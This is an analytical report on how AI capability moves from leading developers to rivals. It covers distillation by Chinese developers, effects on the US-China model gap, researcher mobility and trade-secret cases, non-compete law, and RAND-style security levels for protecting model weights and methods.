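Finally, the usual measure of the gap ignores models that developers have finished but not released. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts the gap at under two months by release date, because Kimi K2.6 came out in April and slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. But it argues that the true gap was about six months, since Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model in February and Moonshot probably released K2.6 within weeks of finishing it. The six-month figure matters more for predicting who will reach a dangerous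 ability first. Public models matter more for distillation, because customers can copy only the models they have access to.

### Whether the outputs explain the small gap

Anthropic says the Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design (AsiaOne reports both views).

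CNAS gives the most careful argument that distillation has a large effect. It reasons that capable, well-funded companies in a competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation unless it were worthwhile. It also cites a Fudan University researcher who said Chinese companies must stop relying on shortcuts, a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that the practice was widespread, and China's weaker industry for expert data. The US agencies argue similarly, inferring from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation must be central.

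The effort put into these campaigns is evidence that the outputs were valuable, but the campaigns were fairly cheap. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, the February campaigns would have cost $3 million to $8 million. The September total would be $40 million to $100 million, or less if much of it was repeated text. Chinese developers reportedly spend at least five times as much each year with American data-labelling companies. A developer would pay a few million dollars for a modest improvement, so the spending shows only that the outputs were worth more than they cost. The companies also risked their reputations and their access, so they probably valued the outputs somewhat more than the spending alone suggests.

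Lambert thinks the campaigns could meaningfully improve a model's post-training but doubts that they are crucial. One reason is that distillation is difficult. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher unexpectedly makes a student worse, as Kajitsuka and colleagues did with mathematics. The other reason is that in reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts, so a rival can't substitute another model's. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing power. Millidge holds a similar view.

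This argument counts strongly against the idea that a rival could copy its way to a leading model without chips, but less against the idea that outputs help indirectly with reinforcement learning. Anthropic says that some of the traffic was meant to produce tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. CNAS points out that checking a sum is easy, but judging whether an agent has correctly translated a whole codebase into another programming language takes a very capable model. Rivals find good graders and varied tasks hardest to build, so a teacher model's grading and tasks may help them more than its answers do. Lambert considers it very unlikely that DeepSeek used Claude as a live grader during training, since DeepSeek's access was spread over so many accounts. Claude could still have graded a fixed set of examples in advance.

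Lambert also disputes the claim that a distilled model can never surpass its teacher. Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of that to Anthropic distilling Opus well. A rival could likewise distill a public model and surpass it if it added enough of its own reinforcement learning. Overtaking a developer that keeps its best model private would be much harder.

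Both sides could be right about the mechanisms and still disagree about the size of the effect. A short lag doesn't help, because it is the combined result of everything a follower does. The rates used earlier show how little it reveals. If methods improve sixfold a year and the leader's training compute grows fivefold, the leader's effective compute grows thirtyfold a year. The time a follower saves through distillation is then

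months saved = 12 × log(saving in compute) ÷ log(30)

A 1.5-fold saving shortens a follower's lag by about 1.4 months, and a fivefold saving shortens it by about 5.7 months. A follower that is four months behind today would therefore have been between five and ten months behind without distillation. Both savings are plausible, and the four-month gap alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

The pattern of strengths and weaknesses on benchmarks is also inconclusive. CNAS notes that Chinese models come close to American ones on practical coding tests such as SWE-Bench Verified but trail on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation would produce this pattern if coding skills are easier to extract, but so would a decision to spend scarce chips on the skills customers pay for. Lambert adds that Chinese developers treat benchmarks differently and look a bit closer to the frontier than they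 are.

A direct test would be to train the same base model twice, with and without the copied data, and keep everything else the same. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the scale of a leading model, and outsiders have neither the base model nor the data. The Chinese developers have both, could run a smaller version cheaply, and may already know the result.

### Developers that went without

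Some developers have trained strong models without copying competitors, and events have made copying harder for others. Their results lack a proper control group, but they limit what either side of the debate can plausibly claim.

The clearest case is Microsoft's reasoning model from June 2026, which the company trained without distilling any other developer's model, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). The model is almost the same size as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion weights, and activates 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft reports that the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and scored 97.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. In a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

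Opus 4.6 had come out in February, so on this one test Microsoft was about four months behind. That matches Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models, many of which came from developers accused of distillation. A well-funded company can evidently keep up with the followers without copying anyone, so a small gap does not prove theft.

But Microsoft has much more money and computing power than Moonshot. A fair comparison would need a developer with as little compute as Moonshot that also refused to copy, and nobody has identified one. Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.6 on a broader index in about two and a half months. The difference of roughly six weeks is in the direction one would expect if distillation saves time, but the two comparisons use different tests, so it could easily be chance. Microsoft concedes that inherited capabilities are "faster to acquire". Like any recent model trained on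 public text, MAI Thinking 1 may also have picked up some AI-written material from the web.

If copying matters a great deal, rivals should take longer to match an ability found only in a model that its developer keeps from general sale. Zhipu's open-weight model reportedly matched Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview at building exploits after about five months. That is hardly longer than the ordinary lag, so restricting Mythos Preview doesn't seem to have slowed Zhipu much.

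That single case is hard to interpret because, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Zhipu had by then distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, a strong model that anyone could buy. Restricting one model does little when a competitor sells one nearly as good. Still, general release seems to expose a model to more copying. Anthropic says that only one misuse case in its September report involved its Fable or Mythos models, and that case was distillation.

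The restrictions of late 2026 could eventually be more informative. In November, Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips, and American developers were working harder to stop distillation. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that month in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

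Moonshot's reported forecast is about chips, and no Chinese developer has made a comparable forecast about losing access to the outputs of American models. This fits Lambert's view that limits on chips would have a far larger effect than limits on distillation. It is weak evidence, because Moonshot may expect to keep getting the outputs.

If Chinese models do fall to nine months behind in 2027, people on both sides will say the result supports them. The two restrictions arrived together, so a wider gap alone won't show which of them caused it, but where and when the models fall behind might. Losing chips should slow a developer in every area, with fewer and smaller training runs. Losing access to a rival's outputs should hurt most in the skills that the campaigns targeted, such as tool use and agentic coding, and least in mathematics, where Lambert notes there are plenty of other models to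 learn from. The loss of outputs should also show up within one or two rounds of post-training, whereas models already in training could hide the loss of chips for many months.

### How large the gap would be if the leaders slowed down

People care about the lag partly because it seems to show how long a leader could pause for safety work. Abu Baker reasons this way and concludes that the American developers could pause for about a month without losing the lead to China.

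tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, object that today's lag describes a race in which the leaders are running at full speed. They ask how large the gap would be if the leaders slowed down. To answer that, they separate capabilities that Chinese developers build with their own chips, talent and data from capabilities that come from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models in research. They single out distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and is comparatively easy to fix.

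Two rivals with the same lag can take very different times to catch up, depending on how much of their progress comes from copying. Suppose a leader improves by one point a month and a rival keeps pace four points behind. The leader then slows to a quarter of a point a month and cuts off the rival's access to its outputs. If the rival's own work adds 0.9 points a month, it catches up in about six months. If its own work adds only 0.3 points and the rest came from copying, it needs more than six years.

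A rival that depends on distillation is therefore less of an obstacle to a slowdown than its current models suggest, because the models it learns from would also improve more slowly. The leaders have more room to slow down if distillation matters as much as Anthropic and CNAS believe, provided they can control access to their models. If Lambert and Millidge are right, rivals would keep advancing on their own, and the leaders would have less room than the lag implies. This is slightly odd, since those who worry most about distillation tend to present it as a reason to hurry.

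Cutting off access would matter less at the start of a slowdown than later. A rival that could still use the models already on sale might close most of the four-point gap by distilling them, but would then have no better model to copy. Other help from the United States would continue. Smuggled chips would keep working, and a rival that had learned to build its own environments by studying purchased ones would still know how.

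In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues against relying on the lag in research and says the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. That advantage would matter more as AI takes over more of the research, because more chips would then mean more researchers as well as more experiments. A slowdown in training would leave those chips in place, and the leaders could speed up again if a rival came too close.

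The main risks to this argument are that China might pool its chips in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate, and that export controls might fail during the slowdown. Parrack considers both. A third risk is that the leader might not notice a rival catching up, because public benchmarks would not reveal a model that a Chinese developer or the Chinese government kept private.

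## Staff who change employer and the trade-secret cases

A developer can count suspicious requests to its models, but it has no record of what an engineer remembers after leaving for a competitor. AI researchers change jobs often. About half of the roughly 100 AI experts OpenAI had hired since 2016 had left by 2024, according to an estimate in The Economist's *The AI brain drain affecting big tech such as Meta*. All eight researchers who wrote the paper that introduced the transformer had also left Google. Seven founded companies and one joined OpenAI.

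### What experienced staff know

Much of an engineer's experience is knowing which ideas fail, and developers seldom publish their failures. A new colleague can save a team weeks of computing time with one casual remark about a change that a competitor already tested and dropped.

Large training runs also go wrong in ways that are hard to diagnose. When Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, the loss jumped on about 20 occasions. Each time, the engineers went back to a saved copy from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. The same batches caused no jump at a different point in training, so the data alone was not the cause. Meta's engineers had to restart the training of OPT-175B by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures.

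Google and Meta have published these remedies, but reading about them doesn't give anyone practice in telling a harmless jump from one that will ruin the run. Each day of indecision wastes the work of thousands of chips.

Someone who has watched many ideas go from a small test to a full-sized run is also better at judging which small results to trust. Suppose a developer has 20 promising ideas, four of which work at full scale, and has enough computing power for four large tests a year. If it picks ideas at random, it will find 0.8 good ones a year on average. If an experienced researcher picks them and is right half the time, it will find two with the same computing power.

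### The laser laboratories

The classic evidence that such skill moves with people comes from physics. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins described laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. He found none that had got the laser working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one. Talking to a go-between who had never built one did not help, and even contact with a successful builder did not guarantee success.

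The laser's builders could not have written down everything that mattered, because they did not know all of it. At first nobody realised that certain electrical leads had to be short. Physicists who copied the layout of a working laser got short leads without knowing why they needed them.

Software is easier to copy than a laser, which a physicist had to rebuild by hand. Training code does much the same thing for anyone who has a copy and similar chips. Written descriptions have also worked better in AI. Starting from DeepSeek's report, Yu and colleagues needed only two months to match its reinforcement learning result on a Qwen model. Collins's finding probably applies best to full pre-training runs, which a team can seldom afford to repeat.

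### Job records from thousands of companies

The broadest evidence about AI staff comes from ordinary companies. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023. They identified about 1.2 million workers by searching job titles and descriptions for AI-related terms, then traced their moves between employers. Of the 3,502 public companies in the sample, 2,189 had hired AI staff from almost 16,000 other employers.

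For each company, they calculated how heavily its sources of AI staff had invested in AI:

AI pool = Σ (AI share of the source's workforce) × (share of the company's AI hires from that source)

The sum covers every employer from which the company had hired AI staff in the past five years. Suppose a company hired three AI workers from a start-up where 10% of the staff work on AI, and one from a bank where 1% do. Its AI pool is then 7.75%. Wang and colleagues tested whether companies with a larger pool had higher sales than others with the same materials, capital and labour.

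They did, but only slightly. The elasticity was about 0.005, so doubling the pool was associated with about 0.35% more sales. Earlier studies of general IT staff found an effect four to six times as large, but those workers made up about 2% of the workforce and AI workers only 0.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that, relative to their numbers, AI workers bring a new employer two to three times as much benefit as general IT staff. Their rounded figures give a ratio closer to two.

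Companies benefited from hiring people whose previous employers did a lot of prototyping and controlled experiments, or had a flat hierarchy by the study's measure. Once the study controlled for either trait, hiring from AI-intensive employers in general brought no clear benefit. Staff from employers with either trait tended to have broader jobs and to get larger pay rises when they moved. That would make sense if people learn more transferable skills by following an experiment from start to finish.

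The measure of flatness is doubtful, however. It divides the number of employees by the number of management levels, and the study counts at most 12 levels. A company with 100,000 employees and 10 levels scores 10,000, while a start-up with 50 employees and five levels scores 10, so the measure may largely reflect company size. When the study included both conditions, only flatness still mattered, so the study's most robust result could simply be that hiring from large companies is beneficial.

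Successful companies may also attract better staff, which would produce the same correlation even if the staff brought no useful knowledge. Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out using differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete clauses, which affect where people can move but not how good the hiring company is. They also ran a second check using the source companies' hiring patterns. Both checks found an effect in the same direction as the main result, though they do not rely on the size of those estimates.

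The study is only indirect evidence about rivalry between leading AI developers. No recipient in the sample is a private company, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and the study measures sales instead of model capability. Few of the 1.2 million workers can have trained a large model, and an average over so many jobs would hide any small group of people worth far more than the rest. Meta evidently believed that such a group exists, since it reportedly offered some researchers packages of $200 million to $500 million in 2025.

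### Companies founded or rebuilt by hiring

If a few people carry most of the valuable know-how, companies that start with such people should produce good models quickly. The table shows how long several developers took to produce a notable model after their founding or a major round of hiring.

| Developer and starting point | Model | Months | How good it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, founded early 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | About 26 | Close to ChatGPT |
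| xAI, founded March 2023 | Grok-1, November 2023 | 8 | About level with GPT-3.5, then a year old |
| xAI | Grok 3, February 2025 | 23 | Among the best on sale |
| Mistral, founded April 2023 | Mixtral, December 2023 | 8 | About level with GPT-3.5 |
| DeepSeek, founded July 2023 | DeepSeek LLM, November 2023 | 4 | Better than GPT-3.5 in DeepSeek's own tests |
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | 18 | About level with o1 |
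| Microsoft, hired Inflection's staff March 2024 | MAI Thinking 1, June 2026 | 27 | About four months behind on one coding test |
| Meta, hiring drive of mid-2025 | Muse Wonder, October 2026 | 15 | Well behind the leader |

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and included several of the people who had built GPT-3. They may have matched GPT-3 within about six months, though that is an outsider's guess. They had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but delayed its release, so the 26 months in the table overstate how long the work took.

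Mistral's three founders came from DeepMind and Meta, and two of them had worked on Meta's LLaMA. Mistral also used Meta's weights, retraining one of its early models from Llama 2. Elon Musk started xAI with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, then built a data centre with 100,000 chips before training Grok 3.

Microsoft and Meta already had plenty of money and chips when they recruited AI staff from other developers. Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. For part of the next two years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited the models Microsoft could train, which partly explains the long wait for its own models. Meta recruited from OpenAI, Google and others in 2025, and in October of that year laid off more than 600 people from its AI division. Artificial Analysis gave Meta's new model Muse Wonder 44 points on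 its index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The score does not cover Meta's other new model, Muse Wonder Full.

DeepSeek is the main counterexample. It grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that already had AI staff and thousands of Nvidia chips. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers. More than half had never left China for study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions, so few can have learned their trade at a leading American developer. DeepSeek still reached the level of GPT-3.5 at least as fast as Mistral and xAI did.

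### Knowledge, ability or money

A company founded by famous researchers might do well because they remember how their old employer trained its models, because they are unusually able, or because their names attract money and chips. Mistral raised €105 million within about two months of its founding, before it had a product. Investors were paying for all three advantages, so we can't tell from its quick success which mattered most.

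The dates help a little, because remembered methods should be worth most in the first year or two and then lose value as better ones replace them. If methods improve sixfold a year, they improve about ninefold in the 15 months between Meta's hiring drive and Muse Wonder. By then, most of what the new staff had known about their former employers' training recipes was out of date. Knowledge of GPT-3 could have given Anthropic a quick start in 2021, but it cannot explain why Anthropic has some of the best models five years later. Ability, later hiring and a great deal of computing power are better explanations.

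Judging by DeepSeek's first model, the knowledge that staff take to a new employer is valuable mainly while few people have it. In 2021 very few people had trained a model as large as GPT-3, and a rival could hardly have gained their experience without hiring them. By late 2023 papers, open weights and public software covered much of what a team needed to reach GPT-3.5, and able newcomers with enough chips could work out the rest. The basic methods for reasoning models have probably spread in the same way since 2024.

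Meta's experience comes closest to a test of hiring alone, because the company had the chips before it had the people. The new staff did not bring it level with the leaders in 15 months. Meta might have fallen further behind without them, however, since its previous models, released in April 2025, had been a disappointment. Epoch AI was still treating the hiring drive as an open question in April 2026. The result so far suggests that very expensive hiring can keep a rich company competitive but does not quickly give it the lead.

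Outsiders can't separate the explanations much further, but a developer could, because it has records of which experiments its teams chose and which of the ideas worked at full scale. If the success rate rose soon after an experienced researcher joined and then fell back over the next year, the researcher had probably brought knowledge, while a lasting rise would suggest ability. In both cases, the developer would have to account for any growth in the compute available for experiments.

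Staff also move in both directions, and the leading developers' higher pay helps them keep the best people. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI. Hiring therefore probably transfers more know-how between American companies than from American companies to Chinese ones, though a few senior people who returned to China could matter a lot.

### The files Linwei Ding took

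The best-documented court case about what departing staff take with them concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its custom network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. They would have helped a rival build the computing systems used to train models, but the trial did not concern any model's weights.

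While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Google locked him out of its network in late 2023 after learning that he had presented to investors in China.

Prosecutors and the defence disputed whether the files helped Zhisuan. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors said the files let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process". The defence replied that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. It also pointed out that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents. None of the reported evidence shows that Zhisuan built such a supercomputer or trained a competitive model. Even with perfect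 plans, it would have needed a chip manufacturer and a huge amount of money.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

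On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day and ordered restitution of nearly $190,000 (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). Ding was appealing at the time (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

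### xAI's suits against Li and OpenAI

The case of Xuechen Li relates more closely to training models. Li joined xAI in February 2024 after a doctorate at Stanford, as one of its early engineers. The company's complaint, quoted in Keegan's *Musk’s xAI sues former employee, alleging theft of trade secrets*, dates the alleged copying to 25 July 2025, the day Li finished selling about $7 million of xAI shares. Li resigned three days later, intending to join OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI says Li admitted the theft in writing.

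In September 2025, Li's lawyer accepted that the court would issue a temporary restraining order. By then, xAI was accusing Li of taking its "entire code base". Li also faced a criminal investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). A developer's whole code base could contain much of its training recipe, so losing it to a competitor would be serious. Li has denied wrongdoing, and OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. The suit against Li was still open in June 2026.

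xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of recruiting staff in order to obtain secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes Lin's finding that the complaint pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left for it at around the same time.

The amended complaint came closer than the other cases to a dispute over know-how in someone's head. It concerned a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI lagged in reinforcement learning and other post-training methods, which Li understood, and that OpenAI wanted to learn how xAI had built Grok 4. In June Lin dismissed this version too and barred xAI from trying again. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports Lin's reasoning that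 employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that a court could not infer from this that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential.

### Why courts mostly see copied files

Nearly all the known cases involve copying. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (2025) reports that X Corp., Musk's social media company, accuses Yao Yue, a former head of infrastructure efficiency, of copying six million lines of source code to USB drives and using it to found a company. That code runs a website and has little to do with training models. Scale AI's complaint against Mercor also concerned downloaded documents.

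Copying a file is much easier to prove than disclosing or using a remembered secret. A company's computers record who opened a file and where it went, and a court can compare the copy with the original, but nobody records an engineer telling a new colleague that a certain learning rate is too high. American law does not generally excuse people who take a secret in their memory instead of on a drive, but the former employer has to identify the secret and show that the employee disclosed or used it. The law also lets people use the general skill they have gained at work, and good judgement about experiments mostly counts as general skill.

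In one unusual case involving spoken information, prosecutors accuse a former engineer on OpenAI's product team of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. They argued that the engineer should stay in custody because of "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia" (Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*). The accusation is unproven, and it is unclear what the device may have recorded. A recording of executives would be more likely to contain plans and results than the detailed know-how of the people who run the training.

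No court in these cases has found that stolen know-how made a rival's model better. This is only weak evidence that theft is useless, because a prosecutor can win a conviction without proving that anyone gained, and companies tend to catch careless people before they have had time to build anything. A rival that learned a useful recipe from a discreet new employee would probably never appear in court.

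### Non-compete clauses

An employer could try to prevent this kind of transfer with a non-compete clause, which bars staff from working for a competitor for a set time after they leave. California, where many leading American developers are based, has refused to enforce most such clauses since 1872. Since 2024 its law has also covered clauses signed in other states. Judges in some other states may block a move because the new job would inevitably lead the employee to disclose secrets, but California's courts have rejected this argument. Californian developers must therefore rely on confidentiality agreements, trade-secret suits and generous pay for those who stay.

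Non-competes reduce how often workers change employers. Michigan repealed its ban on them in 1985, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that inventors there became about 8% less likely to change employers, compared with inventors in states that still did not enforce the clauses. Wang and colleagues cite research that credits California's ban with increasing mobility among its computer workers and helping Silicon Valley to form.

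The rules differ elsewhere. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban almost all non-competes nationwide, but a court in Texas blocked the rule and the agency dropped its appeal the next year. China allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing researchers on full pay for up to a year while barring them from joining competitors.

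If methods become six times as efficient each year, a researcher who waits 12 months arrives with methods about a sixth as efficient as the latest ones. Good judgement would lose much less value during the wait, so a non-compete protects recipes better than tacit knowledge. A non-compete would also be hard to enforce against someone who moved to a country whose courts ignored it. It can also trap staff who want to leave because they think their employer is careless about safety. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over such concerns, and a strict non-compete would have delayed them.

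DeepMind's waiting periods reportedly vary from person to person, so they could be a useful test. If researchers who sat out a full year were worth almost as much to their new employers as those who sat out a few months, their value came mainly from ability. A sharp fall in value with longer waits would mean that much of it came from what they remembered.

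## Expert judgements on what can be protected and at what cost

Non-compete clauses are one of many protections a developer could try, and for most of them nobody has good data on how much know-how they keep from rivals. The next best evidence is the judgement of people who defend or attack computer systems for a living. RAND has collected such judgements twice, first about model weights and then about methods.

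### How RAND set its security levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. Most of the others worked in national security or commercial information security. The study divides attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. For each class, it describes a security level that should stop attackers in that class.

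In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended this scheme to algorithmic insights. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and held eight longer interviews. Participants gave yes-or-no judgements on which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which defences would help. The researchers converted these answers into scores from 1 to 5 and used the gaps between the attackers' and defences' scores to find draft levels that were too weak or too strict.

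| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some measures for weights | Some measures for methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with $1,000 and a few days | Access controls, multifactor login | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | A professional hacker with $10,000 and a few weeks | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten criminals with $1 million and several months, or an insider | Staff use weights only through software that makes copying hard | Formal compartments with codewords, no personal devices for research |
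| 4 | A state team of 100 with $10 million and a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Separate encryption for each compartment, limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people, $1 billion and several years | Storage on a completely isolated network | Staff confined to one compartment, no remote work, possibly living on site |

Each security level includes the ones below it, and a company can choose different levels for different assets. Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice. In 2024 RAND considered level 5 not yet possible for weights and thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

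### Human weaknesses and technical ones

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 kinds of attack in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- stealing login details
- breaking the access controls
- getting round the access controls
- attacks specific to AI systems
- recruiting, pressuring or manipulating people
- surveillance and other indirect access to data or networks
- physical access to equipment
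- attacks through suppliers

The earlier study contained 38 of the 44. Most of the six new ones involve someone talking, watching or listening, because a method, unlike a terabyte of weights, can leak in a conversation.

Workshop participants consistently put the human category first. They worried about spies and about employees who reveal too much at a conference or over dinner without noticing. They thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, including former employees, exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered-with open-source software.

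Several of those weaknesses are technical but result from someone's carelessness, so the contrast between human and cyber threats is less sharp than it first appears. Three of the 20 participants specialised in human intelligence attacks, which may also have raised the ratings a little. Still, the ranking makes sense for know-how that a person can convey in a sentence.

### What a feasibility rating measures

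A high rating means that an attack would probably work, though a rival might gain little from it. In the 2024 study, experts estimated the chance that one operation by a given class of attacker could successfully use a technique against an average technology company with basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never got them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted this method and state that they did not try to assess the impact of any particular theft.

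An estimate of capability transferred would need two more quantities:

expected gain = chance of obtaining the know-how × share the rival can use × value if fully used

Suppose a conversation with an engineer has a 50% chance of producing a tip that saves a rival one week, and an attempt to steal weights has a 2% chance of closing a one-year gap. If the rival can use everything it gets, the conversation saves it half a week on average and the attempted theft saves it about one week, even though the conversation is 25 times as likely to succeed. But a rival can have many conversations, which together could save it more time than the attempted theft.

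The participants were better placed to judge the first quantity than the other two. Only one of the 20 specialised in AI research. People who had trained large models might have ranked the same 44 attacks quite differently if asked how many months each would save.

The ratings are also more than a year old. AI models have become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws since May 2025, so an amateur with $1,000 is probably more dangerous now than the participants assumed.

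### Where the experts disagreed

In both studies the experts mostly agreed about the lower levels and disagreed about the upper ones. Some of RAND's 2024 interviewees thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

In the 2026 study, some people with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were worth the money. Most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. The two groups may disagree because the second has seen more attacks. Many of the national security experts interviewed in 2024 said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, though outsiders can't check this.

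The hardest argument was over how much productivity to give up for strict measures. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that the measures would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption. Settling that would have required an estimate of the secrets' value, which both studies leave out.

### Why the upper levels would change research

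Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who selects training data and needs to know how the efficiency of another team's secret recipe depends on the data mixture. At level 1, Chen reads the whole recipe in the other team's files. At level 2, a manager asks on Chen's behalf and the other team provides a summary. At level 3, someone with clearance writes a version that leaves out the techniques, and the monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert.

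At level 4 two people must approve the request, and the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies Chen's copy. Export restrictions apply to anything Chen writes that draws on the summary. At level 5 Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. An administrator passes the question on, two researchers write an answer, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then supervise the answer's transfer between buildings on a storage device.

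A conversation that takes five minutes in an open company could take days at level 5, and a follow-up question would take days more. Many useful fixes require knowledge from more than one team. The K2 Team, for instance, solved a problem in reinforcement learning by changing the mixture of tasks. If one group had known only about the training failure and another only about the data, they might have taken much longer to find that fix.

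Greenblatt's model of software progress, in which speed is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, gives a rough estimate of how much compartments would slow a developer. Progress would be about 12% slower if compartments made researchers 20% less productive, and about 32% slower if they halved productivity. With a 12% slowdown, a leader would lose about 1.4 months a year to a rival that would otherwise have kept pace with it, so a four-month lead would last just under three years. A company should accept that slowdown only if it thinks leaks are helping its rivals by at least as much.

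### Weight security and the case against perfection

Weights are the easiest of the six channels to guard because they are very large and most staff who use a model never need to read them directly. The architecture is harder to guard because it is small enough for an engineer to remember and more people need to know it.

Large files such as model weights are easier to protect because a developer can limit how fast data leaves its servers. At one megabyte per second, copying the 1.4 terabytes of a model like Kimi K3 would take about 16 days, which gives the developer time to notice the theft. A 100-page training recipe could leave in about a second. RAND's interviewees argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would fail and also harm legitimate use. The sceptics have a point about busy services. A service that writes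 a trillion tokens a day sends out roughly four terabytes of text, so a limit on total traffic would be far too loose to protect the weights. The developer would have to limit each connection and check what passes through it.

The interviewees also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some said weights could never be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, and others called that unnecessary or unrealistic. The interviewees strongly agreed that confidential computing is valuable. It keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it, but it was not ready for large models in mid-2024.

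Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agrees that security should focus on weights. His early 2025 essay *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* answers people who think that developers can't protect AI systems from capable states, or could do so only by slowing research so much that it would not be worth it. Brundage concedes that strict enough security could destroy the advantage it was meant to protect. No company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor, so none could accept measures that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a rival. Requiring security clearances for everyone would also exclude the many foreign researchers on whom American developers depend.

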